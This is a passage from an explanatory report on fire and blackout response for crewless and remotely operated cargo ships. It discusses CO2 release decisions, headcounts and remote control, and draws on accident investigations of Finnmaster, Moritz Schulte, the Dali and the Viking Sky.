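Ships release carbon dioxide (CO2) into a burning engine room to put out the fire, and the gas kills anyone still inside. A remote operator can usually correct a steering mistake but cannot undo a CO2 release, so the decision to release it depends on knowing both how bad the fire is and where everyone is.

Fire or explosion caused 116 of the 807 ship losses worldwide between 2013 and 2022, according to an insurer's count cited in *Collaborative Hazard Control* (Petermann, Steinke and colleagues, 2024).

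### Ten steps

Engine-room fires often start when fuel sprays onto a hot surface. The response has about ten steps, and a crew can take some of them at the same time. The table shows who could take each step on three kinds of ship. The small crew in the table is about four people, as on the imaginary bulk carrier.

| Step | Full crew | Small crew | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detectors, or anyone who smells smoke | Mostly detectors | Detectors |
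| Confirm | Someone goes to look | Someone goes to look, or the ROC checks a second sensor | ROC, with a second sensor |
| Locate | Fire team | Crew and ROC together | ROC, from temperature readings |
| Account for people | Officers at the muster station | Master | ROC, from a record of who has boarded |
| Stop fuel and ventilation | Engineer | Engineer or ROC | ROC or software |
| Close the space | Crew, partly by hand | ROC, with powered doors and dampers | ROC or software |
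| Release the gas | Engineer, on the master's order | Master, or someone the master tells to | Remote master, or software under a rule the master has approved |
| Cool the boundaries | Hose teams | Fixed sprays, perhaps one hose | Fixed sprays |
| Watch for re-ignition | Crew | ROC and crew | ROC |
| Re-enter | Fire team with breathing apparatus | Preferably outside firefighters | Outside firefighters |

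In paragraph 20.2.7 of the MASS Code, IMO says that people should be able to control all active fire protection both remotely and on board, including the measures that contain a fire. This makes the last two columns possible. A ventilation flap that someone has to close by hand would not be enough. Each system should also have its own controls and show its status at the control stations.

### Detecting, confirming and locating

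Confirming a fire can take a long time even with a full crew. On one ship that Petermann and colleagues observed, when a detector went off, a printer on the bridge printed its number. An officer looked the number up in a manual, then sent a runner to see whether there was a fire. Locating, verifying and reporting a possible fire took about 15 minutes. A screen showing the detector on a plan of the ship would replace the printer and the manual, but someone would still have to check whether there was a fire.

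IMO says in paragraph 20.2.4 that the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. Two smoke detectors on the same cable are not independent, because one fault can set off both. A smoke detector and an ordinary camera are better, but steam can register as smoke on both. Heat sensors make a good second source because steam from a small leak will not raise their readings to the level of a fire.

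The ship also has to find the seat of the fire, so that people can choose the right way to put it out. *Fire Fighting Systems for Autonomous Vessels*, Glockling and Savage's study of crewless naval vessels, recommends fibre-optic cable that can measure the temperature at every metre along 20 kilometres. Such a cable could cover most of a ship's machinery and bulkheads, and it works in smoke.

If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, IMO wants a second alarm to sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. This guards against the first alarm going unanswered because a small crew is asleep or a remote operator is busy with another ship.

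Sensors can sometimes warn of a fire before there are flames. The cargo ship Finnmaster caught fire while leaving Hull in September 2021. According to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB)'s *Report on the investigation of the fire and subsequent loss of power* (2025), an engineer investigating a smoke alarm found both exhaust gauges on one generator above 650°C, the top of their scale. Flames broke out next to the engineer shortly afterwards. A remote operator with the same readings could have stopped that generator immediately, since a second one was already running, and might have prevented the fire.

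Glockling and Savage want software to look for combinations of signs, such as falling fuel pressure together with oil mist in the air. They also report that 90% of electrical fires stop when the power is switched off.

### Cutting off fuel and air

Shutting off the fuel and fans is the easiest part of the response to automate, because it is reversible and rarely hurts anyone. It can also matter more than releasing the extinguishing gas. On Finnmaster, nobody closed the remotely operated fuel valves or the manual fire dampers, so fuel and air could still reach the fire. MAIB concluded that the crew could put the fire out mainly because the ship had lost power, which stopped the fuel pump.

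An engine may keep running after its fuel valve is closed. In another fire, on the gas carrier Moritz Schulte, the chief engineer told the master within ten minutes that he had arranged for the fuel valves to be closed. At least 15 minutes later, an engineer in breathing apparatus found a generator still running in the smoke and stopped it by hand. A remote operator should therefore check the engine's speed as well as the valve.

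There are two cautions. Stopping the fuel can black out the ship, and a powered door should always open by hand from the inside.

### Carbon dioxide and the head count

CO2 puts out a fire by displacing the air. When Finnmaster was built, SOLAS required enough gas to fill 40% of the machinery space, or 35% if the casing above it was included, whichever was more. Finnmaster's engine room, with its casing, had a volume of 3,010 cubic metres. The system was designed to empty 42 cylinders into it, each holding 45 kilograms, and a kilogram of CO2 expands to 0.56 cubic metres:

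42 × 45 × 0.56 ÷ 3,010 = 35%

Only 21 cylinders opened, which gives a CO2 concentration of about 18%. MAIB found that this was too little to extinguish the fire. It could still have killed someone, since CO2 is poisonous as well as suffocating, and at 17% a person can lose consciousness within about a minute.

The chief engineer released the gas eight minutes after the alarm, before anyone had counted the 17 people on board. The muster list did not include the whole crew. The engine room was empty, but the officers did not know that at the time. MAIB thinks they put speed ahead of procedure, and the loss of their radios made it harder to check.

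On Moritz Schulte, the master waited. The ship was unloading in Antwerp in August 2020 when a third engineer opened a fuel filter that was still under pressure, and the spray ignited on the exhaust of a running generator. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the engine room fire and subsequent fatality* (2023) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:18 | The fire alarm sounds, and the crew soon find that the third engineer is missing |
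| By 9:28 | The gas is ready, but the master forbids its release, and a search team of two is ready to go in |
| Shortly after | Smoke and heat turn the team back |
| 9:38 | A second attempt fails |
| 9:44 | Two men get in but do not find him |
| 9:57 | Antwerp's firefighters board |
| 10:21 | The firefighters bring him out, having found him with a thermal camera |
| 10:48 | The fire is out |

The third engineer was still breathing after more than an hour, although he died nine days later from the effects of the smoke. Releasing the gas at 9:28 would almost certainly have killed him at once. The case shows why a crew should not assume that a missing person is dead. Waiting was less dangerous than it might have been at sea, because the fire stayed in one part of the engine room and professional help arrived within 40 minutes.

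The count is still needed when an alarm sounds before the release, because someone who has collapsed cannot respond to the alarm. IACS's *UI SC132*, an interpretation by the association of classification societies, requires the alarm to sound for as long as people need to leave the space, and for at least 20 seconds.

The decision is probably hardest on a ship with a small crew. Moritz Schulte had 23 people on board, enough for a search team, an officer to direct it and others to work the pumps and close the vents. On the bulk carrier, with four people, one missing person is enough to delay releasing the gas. If two others go in to search, the master is left alone to run everything else, and the three of them may still be too few to find the missing person.

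The best remedy is an extinguishing system that people can survive. When an engine room caught fire on the MPV Everest in the Southern Ocean in April 2021, with 109 people on board, the crew used water mist. The fire took about two and a half hours to put out and wrecked much of the machinery, but nobody reported an injury, according to *Engine room fire on board MPV Everest* (2023) by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. A ship with a small crew could use mist first and keep the gas until everyone is out.

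Gas is a much more attractive way to fight a fire when nobody is on board. Glockling and Savage point out that people need at least 15% oxygen and fires typically need about 12%, so no concentration puts out a fire and leaves the air safe to breathe. A space that people never enter could be kept below 12% oxygen, which would prevent most fires from starting. But a ship that carries a crew on some voyages would have to restore the oxygen before those voyages.

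### Who should decide on the gas

When people are on board, the master should be too under the on-board rule, and should decide whether to release the gas. The ROC may know more about the fire, because it receives all the temperature readings, while smoke may have driven the crew away from their own panel. But only the crew can do a headcount, so the ROC should send its readings to the master, who can consider them together with the count.

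IMO does not say who should decide. Paragraph 20.2.7 calls for remote control of every active system, so the ROC will be able to trigger a system that could kill the crew. Under paragraph 20.2.5, extinguishing systems should take account of "possible human presence", which gives a designer good grounds to restrict the remote control. For example, whenever anyone is on board, it could work only after the master has confirmed on board that the space is empty.

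The timer suggested earlier for the helm, which lets the ROC take over if nobody on the bridge objects within a minute, would be deadly here, because crew who do not answer may be in the engine room. If the master is unconscious and command has passed ashore, the new master needs positive evidence that the space is empty, such as a call from everyone on board or a video of them all on deck. Without that evidence, the ROC can still cut off the fuel, close the dampers and use water mist.

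If the link fails while the crew are fighting the fire, the onboard controls should work without the ROC. The system should reject any earlier release order from the ROC, as it should with late helm orders, because someone may have gone back inside.

If nobody is on board, the remote master can order the gas released as soon as there is good evidence of a fire. The master could also approve a rule in advance that lets the software release the gas if two independent sensors agree and the communications link is down. Without such a rule, a fire that cut communications could leave a crewless ship unable to use the gas, its best defence.

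But the ship must be known to be empty. Technicians, survivors from another ship or stowaways may be on board. As with the padlocks on machinery, each technician could hold a key, and the gas would stay locked until every key was back in its box. This would also satisfy IMO's provision on isolating the system before anyone enters a compartment. But if a technician goes home with a key, the ship will sail without protection unless the ROC checks for missing keys.

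One reason to keep the evacuation alarm on crewless ships is that stowaways will not take a key. IMO calls for an onboard warning before and during the release of the extinguishing agent, with no exception for empty ships. The warning delays the release by only twenty seconds and gives anyone on board a chance to escape.

### What a false alarm costs

Gas released by mistake on a ship with no one aboard kills nobody, but it is still expensive because the engines will probably have to stop and the ship may need a tug. The ship also has no gas left if a real fire starts before someone refills the cylinders. Glockling and Savage suggest carrying several charges of gas.

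The remote master has to decide whether to release the gas now or wait for another check. Let *p* be the probability that the fire is real, *D* the extra damage a real fire does during the wait, and *F* the cost of a needless release. Releasing now is better if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If a needless release costs $200,000 and waiting during a real fire would add $300,000 of damage, the master should release the gas once the chance of a real fire exceeds 40%.

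Nobody seems to publish how often ships' fire detectors give false alarms, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose a ship has one real engine-room fire and 400 false alarms in 200 years of operation. Suppose every check detects the real fire, a second sensor wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, and an operator looking at a camera wrongly confirms 10% of those.

| Evidence | False alarms left | Chance that the fire is real |
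|---|---|---|
| One detector | 400 | 0.2% |
| A second sensor agrees | 4 | 20% |
| The operator also sees a fire | 0.4 | 71% |

In this example, the master should wait for the third check before releasing the gas. The result depends heavily on the sensors being independent. If a common cause such as steam makes the second sensor wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a real fire after all three checks is only 20%, and releasing the gas would still be a mistake.

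An action needs less evidence of fire if taking it unnecessarily costs less. If an unnecessary stop of the suspect generator costs $3,000, the threshold is about a 1% probability of fire, so the software could stop the generator as soon as the second sensor also indicates a fire. This is one reason to prefer systems that people can operate separately over a single button that activates everything.

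The formula is no use when someone is missing, because it would require putting a price on that person's life. Frequent false alarms can make a crew slower to respond to a real one.

### After the release

The master needs to know whether the gas reached the fire. On Finnmaster, an engineer found out by going alone into the room where the cylinders were, after the fans had stopped and while gas was leaking from the system. Leaks and a hose fitting that its maker had not drilled all the way through together caused the failure. Technicians had serviced the system six months earlier without finding the fault.

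On Finnmaster, a light showing that someone had pressed the release button would have been misleading. A remote operator needs to see the pressure in each cylinder and the concentration of gas in the engine room. Finnmaster had handles for opening the remaining cylinders manually, though nobody used them. A crewless ship needs a second way to open its cylinders from shore.

CO2 does little to cool the metal, and a fire can restart when fresh air gets in. Finnmaster's crew re-entered the space 19 minutes after the release, which MAIB thought was probably too soon. On a crewless ship, the space can stay sealed for much longer because nobody on board is anxious to check it. In paragraph 20.2.6, IMO asks for ways to monitor smoke and the temperature in neighbouring spaces, which would help the ROC judge when it is safe to open the space.

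Heat also spreads through steel, so crews hose down the walls and decks around a fire to cool them. The Code's fire chapter does not mention cooling by name. On a crewless ship, fixed sprays would have to do this, and they cannot be moved to a hot spot that the designer did not expect.

Sometimes neither method works. In March 2018, a hold on the container ship Maersk Honam caught fire about 900 nautical miles west of India. The Singapore Ministry of Transport reported that all 27 crew fought the fire by cooling the hold's boundaries and then releasing CO2, but could not put it out. They abandoned ship, leaving four missing, and one of the 23 survivors later died. Fires in solid cargo are especially difficult to put out because the cargo can smoulder for days. Glockling and Savage note that people normally damp down such fires, and conclude that a crewless ship must extinguish every fire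 completely.

### Keeping control of the ship

A fire can also disable the systems that control the ship. IMO states that if a fire is in a single compartment directly linked to control, such as the room that houses the navigation computers, the ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state (20.2.2). A fire in a single compartment with no such link, such as a paint store, should not cause the ship to lose control or need a fallback (20.2.3).

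IMO does not define a direct link. For example, a linen cupboard would have a direct link if both steering cables ran behind it, but a designer could remove the link by running one cable down the other side of the ship. On a ship with one engine, the engine room clearly has a direct link that rerouting cables cannot remove. Such a ship needs a fallback that works without its engine, perhaps anchoring in shallow water. A second engine room would let the ship keep moving.

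Neither paragraph covers a fire that spreads to a second compartment, so closing doors and cooling boundaries protect control of the ship as well as its structure.

The fallback also has to suit the fire. Stopping may let smoke drift over the antennas or the lifeboat, and turning can feed air into a damaged compartment. The master of a crewed ship can see the smoke and change course, but a remote master needs at least a camera and a wind sensor that still work to do the same.

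### An exercise on a Stockholm ferry

When the ship's own systems can't control a fire, outside responders have to deal with it. Paragraph 20.2.8 calls for them to have communication with the ship and the ROC, and for procedures for sending them information during and after a fire. A Swedish exercise gives some idea of how this might work.

*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (2026), by Costa, Bram and three colleagues, most of them at the research institute RISE, uses MF Estelle as its example. Estelle is an automated ferry for 24 passengers that crosses a canal in Stockholm. It normally has one operator on board, but the paper treats it as crewless. As a passenger ferry it would be outside the MASS Code, though the practical problems are similar.

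One person acted as both remote operator and master. The ferry has no ROC, so the researchers covered the bridge windows and left the operator with camera pictures, a chart with laser-sensor data, and the thruster controls. Three members of the Stockholm Fire Department took part, and three researchers played passengers. The emergencies came one after another:

1. A dummy fell overboard. A passenger threw a lifebuoy, the operator kept the ferry nearby, and fire department divers recovered the dummy.
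2. A simulated fire started in the battery space. The operator activated the extinguishing system in the simulation and guided the passengers onto a rescue boat.
3. The operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object. After the operator had anchored it remotely, the firefighters towed it and tried to steer it to a dock.

The researchers then interviewed the operator and the firefighters separately. The operator had felt much calmer than in ordinary drills on board and thought this helped with decisions, but warned that an emergency on a screen could feel like a video game. At the busiest moments, the operator had too many channels to follow between the rescue services, the radio and the passengers. The operator suggested recorded first messages for passengers and a separate safety centre to answer their general questions.

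The firefighters estimated that a boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy. They had to jump onto a ledge to board, and asked for handles and several ways onto the deck. They generally communicated well with the ROC but expected this to become harder in a complicated rescue, when they would normally rely on the crew's knowledge of the ship. "We are not mariners to a 100 percent," one said, and some might be reluctant to use an unfamiliar touch screen.

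They preferred simple physical controls that were the same on every autonomous ferry, such as a panel with three buttons for the most urgent actions. They also wanted manual controls for the ventilation and the anchor in case the link failed. This seems to be the most useful finding for cargo ships, because their designers could otherwise meet the requirement for onboard control with a menu that visiting firefighters can't navigate.

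In the exercise, the remote operator remained master after the firefighters boarded, and the firefighters carried out the operator's instructions. The firefighters became responsible for each passenger when that passenger stepped onto the rescue boat. Costa and colleagues consider the boundary between rescue and salvage unresolved.

The exercise left out several of the hardest problems. The operator had an accurate passenger count, which an operator would need to decide whether to release gas, but the firefighters said that a count could be difficult to confirm without a passenger list. The extinguishing system worked remotely and put out the fire before help arrived, but the real ferry's system cannot yet be activated remotely. The operator also stayed aboard the ferry and could feel it move. Because it involved one operator and one vessel in good weather, the exercise is better evidence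 of what designers have overlooked than of how well a ROC would cope.

### Battery fires

Lithium-ion batteries are a growing source of fires that extinguishing gas may not stop. A damaged cell can go into thermal runaway, in which chemical reactions inside it produce heat faster than it can escape. This heat sets off the same process in neighbouring cells. CO2 can smother the flames around the cells, but the reactions do not need air from the room, so the cells keep heating up and giving off toxic, flammable gas.

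Sealing the compartment can be dangerous in a battery fire, because gas from the cells collects and may explode when someone opens a door or a hot surface ignites it. The usual rule for an engine-room fire is to shut off the ventilation, but a battery room may need a separate exhaust to carry the gas away safely. The operator has to know which kind of fire it is before choosing a response, so a battery room should have its own gas sensors and procedure.

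Water works better because it cools the cells, but it has to reach them inside their casings. The firefighters in Stockholm mentioned submerging the batteries where possible, and wanted to control ventilation to limit toxic smoke. On a ship, the water's weight affects stability, and salt water can cause short circuits.

In a battery fire, delaying the gas for a head count may do less harm than in other fires, since the gas might not stop the fire anyway. But anyone near the smoke has less time, so evacuation should start sooner. A crewless ship can flood its battery room without endangering anyone, if it can operate without the batteries afterwards.

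### Would past fires have been worse without a crew?

Ship fires have shown both the benefits and the harms of having a crew aboard. In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) tried to weigh the two by reviewing reports on 100 accidents. For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely on a crewless ship, and whether the consequences would have been better or worse.

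They judged that 47 of the accidents would have been less likely without a crew and 16 more likely. Most of the improvement was in navigation. They expected crewless ships to avoid 16 of the 19 collisions, for example, many of which resulted from a poor lookout. The 24 fires and explosions looked different:

| Without a crew | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the fire | 6 | 11 | 7 |
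| Consequences | 5 | 3 | 16 |

Crews caused six of the fires by ignoring precautions. Poor maintenance led to seven, and it might be a bigger problem on a crewless ship. In most of the 16 cases with worse consequences, the crew did something a fixed system could not easily do. On the container ship Charlotte Maersk in 2010, the crew rigged hoses, cooled the surroundings and opened containers to put out small fires inside. It took more than 24 hours to bring the fire under control, and extra firefighters stayed on board for another 13 days.

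In the five cases with better consequences, crew members had died or were missing at a critical moment, which delayed the release of CO2. A ship with no one aboard could have released it immediately.

These results were a reasonable first estimate, but the method favours crews in a fire. Wróbel and colleagues' 2017 analysis counted the consequences as worse for an unmanned ship if the crew had inspected an enclosed space or adjusted equipment by hand, and almost any crew fighting a fire will do one or the other. A ship designed to sail without a crew would also have more sensors and fixed systems than the ships in the reports. They acknowledged that their rules made a "worse" verdict easier to reach, and rated the uncertainty as low for only about 30% of their results.

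Accident reports also have the opposite bias, because they leave out the fires that crews prevented. Hansa (2021) made this point about near misses. Glockling and Savage say that crews detect and put out most fires on naval ships themselves. If the same is true of cargo ships, the 2017 figures understate how much crews contribute.

Later work has not settled the matter. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, a statistical study by de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021), starts from the point that ships with few or no people on board put fewer people at risk. The fires on Moritz Schulte and Finnmaster support parts of both arguments. On Moritz Schulte, an engineer started the fire while doing an unnecessary job, and his disappearance delayed the release of the extinguishing gas. On Finnmaster, the fixed extinguishing system partly failed, and people had to finish putting out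 the fire with a portable extinguisher.

There is not yet a comparable set of fires on crewless cargo ships. When a ship is lost, having no crew aboard is clearly better for the people who would have been on it. It may be no better for a town downwind of the cargo or for the firefighters who have to board.

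## Handling a blackout

A blackout is the loss of a ship's main electrical power. It can follow a fire, as it did on Finnmaster, or begin with a fault as small as a loose wire. The ship may lose its steering at once and its engine within seconds. If nobody is on board, it may also lose the equipment that connects it to its remote operators.

### What stops, and in what order

On most large cargo ships, a diesel engine turns the propeller directly, but it usually depends on electric pumps for fuel, cooling water and lubricating oil. Other electric pumps provide the hydraulic pressure that moves the rudder. When the power fails, these pumps stop and the rudder stays where it is. The engine may run for a few more seconds before its protective system detects a fall in pressure and stops it.

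Many cruise ships turn their propellers with electric motors instead. These ships lose propulsion as soon as their generators stop.

Equipment with its own batteries keeps working for a while during a blackout. On a ship built for remote operation, this should include the control computers, some sensors and the link to shore. If no generator starts before the batteries run out, this equipment fails too, and nobody ashore can intervene.

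A blackout can also be partial. On many large ships, the generators produce high-voltage power, and transformers reduce the voltage for the pumps and lights. A fault at a transformer can stop the pumps while the generators run normally. An operator ashore who sees two running generators on the screen may not realise that the ship cannot steer.

### Getting the power back

The quickest remedy is a standby generator, which the ship's power management system starts and connects automatically. The generator can carry the ship's normal load, so the crew may notice little more than a flicker of the lights.

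A separate emergency generator also starts if the normal supply fails. It has its own fuel tank and switchboard, outside the engine room, but it is small. The one on the container ship Dali produced 200 kilowatts, about 5% of the output of one of the ship's smaller main generators. It could supply the navigation equipment, the radios and a steering pump at low speed, but not the pumps that the main engine needed.

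Once main power is back, the control system has to restart the pumps in sequence. An electric motor draws several times its normal current as it starts, so starting them all together could overload the generator and cause another blackout. The engine restarts last. On the Dali, someone had to move the control lever to "stop", wait for the oil and cooling pumps, and then move the lever ahead.

The worst case is dead ship, in which the machinery has stopped and there is no stored energy ready to restart it. The crew might then start the emergency generator with a hand-wound spring, use it to run a compressor, fill an air bottle and start a main generator with the air. A ship without a crew needs a reserve of compressed air or battery power that nothing else can use.

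SOLAS sets the main time limits in chapter II-1:

| Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds | An automatic emergency generator takes up its load; on ships with large rudders, the steering gear gets another power supply |
| 30 minutes | The ship has enough emergency power to help restore propulsion from dead ship |
| 18 hours | On a cargo ship, emergency power keeps the navigation lights, radios and most other emergency services running |

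The 30-minute limit determines what equipment a ship carries, but it does not guarantee that people will recover from a blackout that quickly. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), there is no standard time for recovering from a full blackout, which can take minutes to days.

Even a 45-second wait for emergency power can be too long. At 10 knots, a ship travels up to about 230 metres in that time, so a ship that meets the rule could hit a quay 200 metres ahead before its emergency generator connects. Emergency power then restores the steering but usually not the engine, so the rudder remains much less effective.

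### The Dali

The Dali, a 300-metre container ship, left Baltimore shortly after midnight on 26 March 2024 with 21 crew and two pilots. It lost power on its way out of the harbour and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge just over four minutes later. The bridge collapsed, and six road workers died. The NTSB gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25:00 | Low-voltage power fails with the ship at 8.9 knots, 975 metres from the bridge. The steering and cooling pumps stop |
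| 1:25:08 | The main engine shuts down |
| 1:25:58 | The electrician closes two breakers by hand, and low-voltage power returns |
| 1:25:59 | The senior pilot telephones to have the bridge closed |
| 1:26:10 | The emergency generator connects |
| 1:27:02 | The pilot orders the crew to drop an anchor |
| 1:27:04 | High-voltage and low-voltage power both fail |
| 1:27:07 | The standby generator restores high-voltage power |
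| 1:27:36 | The electrician closes another pair of breakers, and low-voltage power returns |
| About 1:27:56 | The third engineer restarts a fuel pump |
| 1:28:21 | Police finish closing the bridge to traffic |
| 1:28:59 | The anchor chain starts to run out |
| 1:29:09 | The ship hits the pier at 6.4 knots |

The first blackout began with one loose wire among thousands of connections. A label around the wire's end had kept it from going fully into its terminal. When the wire lost contact, a breaker opened and cut off the transformer that supplied the low-voltage system.

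The crew had switched to that transformer only the day before the accident, when the ship lost power twice in port. They had used the other one for at least seven months before that. A fault in idle reserve equipment can go unnoticed until the equipment is needed. Ships without crews should therefore switch between their main and reserve equipment regularly, well away from land.

The second blackout had a different cause. Two generators were getting their fuel from a flushing pump, which the shipbuilder had installed to clean the pipes. The proper supply pumps would have restarted automatically when power returned, but the flushing pump did not. The fuel pressure dropped, the generators slowed, and the power management system disconnected them. The same pump had caused one of the blackouts in port the day before.

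### The Dali's engine

The main engine shut down because its cooling pumps had lost power. The bridge crew could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm. The NTSB considers it unrealistic to expect this of people on a dark bridge with many other alarms sounding. Without the shutdown, the engine could have kept turning slowly ahead until the second blackout, giving the pilots nearly two more minutes of thrust.

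The shipbuilder had set up this shutdown to meet one classification society's rules, and it remained in place although the society that approved the finished ship did not require it.

The crew could hardly have restarted the engine in the time available. The cooling pumps did not start until 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned, so the crew could not have restarted the engine before about 1:26:43. The second blackout came 21 seconds later. After that, the earliest restart would have been at 1:28:21, with 48 seconds left.

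The crew lost most of the first minute because they had left the transformer breakers in manual mode, which no rule or company procedure forbade. In automatic mode, the other transformer would have taken over after about 10 seconds instead of 58. The cooling pumps could then have restarted by 1:25:55, and the crew might have had the engine for about a minute before the second blackout. The NTSB does not claim that this would have saved the bridge.

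The emergency generator was also late. It took 70 seconds to connect, which was 25 seconds too long, probably because a switch did not register in time that the air damper on its radiator was open. At 8.9 knots, the ship travels about 115 metres in 25 seconds. In tests after the accident, the generator connected on time.

### The same four minutes with a remote crew

Suppose the Dali had sailed with the same machinery and nobody on board. The table shows which steps a remote crew could have taken.

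| Step on the Dali | From ashore |
|---|---|
| Find the failure and close the breakers | Possible if the breakers, control system and link all have battery power |
| Cancel the engine shutdown within six seconds | Very unlikely |
| Restart the flushing pump | Impossible, since its controls were beside the pump, two decks below the control room |
| Free a stuck damper on the emergency generator | Impossible, though nobody on the Dali had time to do it either |
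| Steer | Possible once a steering pump has power |
| Restart the engine | Possible with the bridge's engine controls at the ROC, but there was hardly any time |
| Drop the anchor | Possible only with a remote release |
| Have the bridge closed and call a tug | Possible, and perhaps quicker |

The remote crew would also have needed reliable information. Just after the first blackout, the helmsman and second mate told the pilot that the ship still had steering, but none of its three steering pumps had power. An operator ashore could make the same mistake if the screen showed the rudder order but not the rudder's actual position and the state of the pumps.

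When the Dali blacked out, its voyage data recorder captured no engine or rudder data for almost a minute, because the unit that collected this data had no backup power. The ship's automatic identification system, which broadcasts to other vessels, kept sending its position, speed and heading. A remote operator relying on the same arrangement would have seen the ship start to swing towards the pier without knowing why.

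A remote crew might have warned people better. The senior pilot called a dispatcher 59 seconds after the power failed. The dispatcher called the police duty officer, who called the patrols at each end of the bridge, and the police had stopped all traffic two minutes and 22 seconds after the pilot's call. Nobody warned the road workers. The NTSB thinks they might have had time to drive to a surviving part of the bridge if someone had told them when the patrols got their orders. An operator ashore has a working telephone whatever happens on the ship, and could have each bridge's direct number on the screen before the ship reaches it.

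Even so, a ship with a remote crew would probably have hit the bridge too. The NTSB found that the crew and pilots on board acted promptly, but the ship lost propulsion too close to the bridge to avoid it. The breaker setting, the choice of fuel pump and the shutdown setting mattered more than anything people did in those four minutes, and a company can check all three before a ship leaves port.

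### The Viking Sky

The cruise ship Viking Sky had more time, but restoring its power took much longer. On 23 March 2019 it blacked out in a storm off Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. It came within a ship's length of running aground. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) describes the incident in *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024).

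The ship had four diesel generators, which also powered its propulsion motors, and one of them was out of service. The other three had too little lubricating oil in their tanks. As the ship pitched and rolled, the pipes that drew oil from the tanks sucked in air, the oil pressure fell, and the protective systems stopped the engines.

A low-oil alarm had sounded on the first night of the voyage, and four more followed on the morning of the accident. Each cleared within a minute or so, presumably because the oil had sloshed back, and the engineers acknowledged them without adding oil. The heavy-weather checklist included getting the oil to the right level, and the crew logged the checklist as complete about 40 minutes before the blackout.

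The engineers could read the oil levels on a screen or measure them by hand. The table gives the levels in cubic metres:

| Generator | When the ship was new | By hand on the day of the accident | On the screen on the day of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The first column makes the drop in oil level for generators 2 and 4 look larger than it was. These generators were probably not running when the ship was new, and a running engine holds some of the oil itself. But the levels were still low, and nobody had told the crew what the levels should be.

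Generators 4 and 2 shut down at 13:45. The engineers restarted generator 2 after 11 minutes, but it stopped again at 13:58:31, along with generator 1, and the ship lost all main power. The emergency generator supplied its switchboard within about 20 seconds, so the bridge kept its lights, radios and navigation equipment, but the ship was drifting towards the rocks at about four knots.

### Thirty-nine minutes in the engine room

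At first the engineers tried to restart the generators without adding oil. They started pumping oil into the tanks at about 14:12, almost 14 minutes after the blackout. Then they had to reset the alarm at the engine, start the engine there, and reset the system again in the control room. A few attempts failed because they did the steps in the wrong order.

Generator 2 was supplying the main switchboard by 14:22. The first propulsion motor came online at 14:31, and from about 14:37 the ship had both motors and enough power to move slowly ahead. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand because the propellers kept coming out of the water and speeding up. An electrician stood by to reset the motors whenever they tripped.

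NSIA found that the crew had practised blackouts, but never a full one without a standby generator. About 1,000 alarms in the first 10 seconds also made the cause harder to find. Neither fact fully explains the delay in adding oil. NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) makes 14 recommendations, including that ships should record sound in the engine control room. In its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the Norwegian Maritime Authority praises the investigation as thorough but does not endorse all of its recommendations and conclusions.

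A shore crew could have pumped the oil with remote controls and emergency power for the pumps and valves, but could not have reset the alarms. That had to be done at the engines before the generators would return to remote control. A designer could allow a remote reset, but would also have to automate the sequence, since even engineers beside the machines got it wrong. Resetting the motors remotely would require a link that stayed up while the ship rolled by as much as 14 degrees.

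The best time to act from shore would have been before the blackout. The ship lost power nearly nine hours after the morning's first low-oil alarm and 21 minutes after the first alarm for low oil pressure. The engineers connected a generator about 10 minutes after they started pumping oil. An engineer ashore who took the pressure alarm seriously might have prevented the blackout by operating a pump and a valve.

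Porathe (2023) argues instead, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, that the crew should have had the chance to keep the engines running despite the risk of damage, because sheltered water was only half an hour away. His proposed display for remote operators includes a "defer engine shutdown" option. But Porathe wrote before NSIA published its final report, which shows that the engines were drawing in air instead of oil. Deferring the shutdown might have gained a few minutes, which could be enough to miss a rock, but the engines probably would not have lasted half an hour.

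### Running an engine room from ashore

Both ships had engineers on board, so neither accident is a direct test of remote engine control. But both show what people can miss when they rely on data from a distance.

Synergy, the company that managed the Dali, could monitor the ship's machinery from shore in real time. Its technical staff were in touch with the crew at least once a day and inspected the ship twice a year, for a week or more each time. Yet the NTSB found that they did not know the crew had been using the flushing pump to supply the generators for at least seven months. The chief engineer had mentioned the arrangement in a January 2024 email copied to the ship's technical manager. At least one other Synergy ship was using its flushing pump the same way.

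Synergy's staff were supporting the crew rather than standing watch. An engineer at a ROC would presumably look at the data more closely, but the fuel pressure was normal until the power failed. To find the problem, a remote engineer would have needed to know which pump was running and whether it would restart by itself. IMO asks in paragraph 24.2.6 for monitoring that can assess how robust and reliable the systems are. For a blackout, this could mean a screen that shows which generator would start, which breakers would close and which pumps would stay off if the power failed now.

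On the Viking Sky, the oil-level data was poor. The sensors could measure up to 15 metres of liquid, but the oil was only about half a metre deep, so even small sensor errors were large relative to the oil level. NSIA also found that the software's model of generator 1's tank understated the oil by 568 litres, though the shipyard puts the error at 46 litres. The engineers stopped trusting the readings and treated the alarms as false.

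The crew also lowered the alarm limits over time, probably to reduce the number of alarms. Any engineer could do this, and the system kept no record of who had changed a limit or why. A remote engineer who trusted those limits would have started the watch with a wrong idea of the ship's condition.

A crewless ship has nobody to measure the oil by hand at sea, so it needs a second sensor of a different type, and someone should check both sensors against a hand measurement whenever the ship is in port. IMO says in paragraph 24.2.9 that resilience to machinery failures should suit the mode of operation. A sensible reading is that a ship needs more reserve equipment when it sails without engineers.

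### When a blackout cuts off the operator

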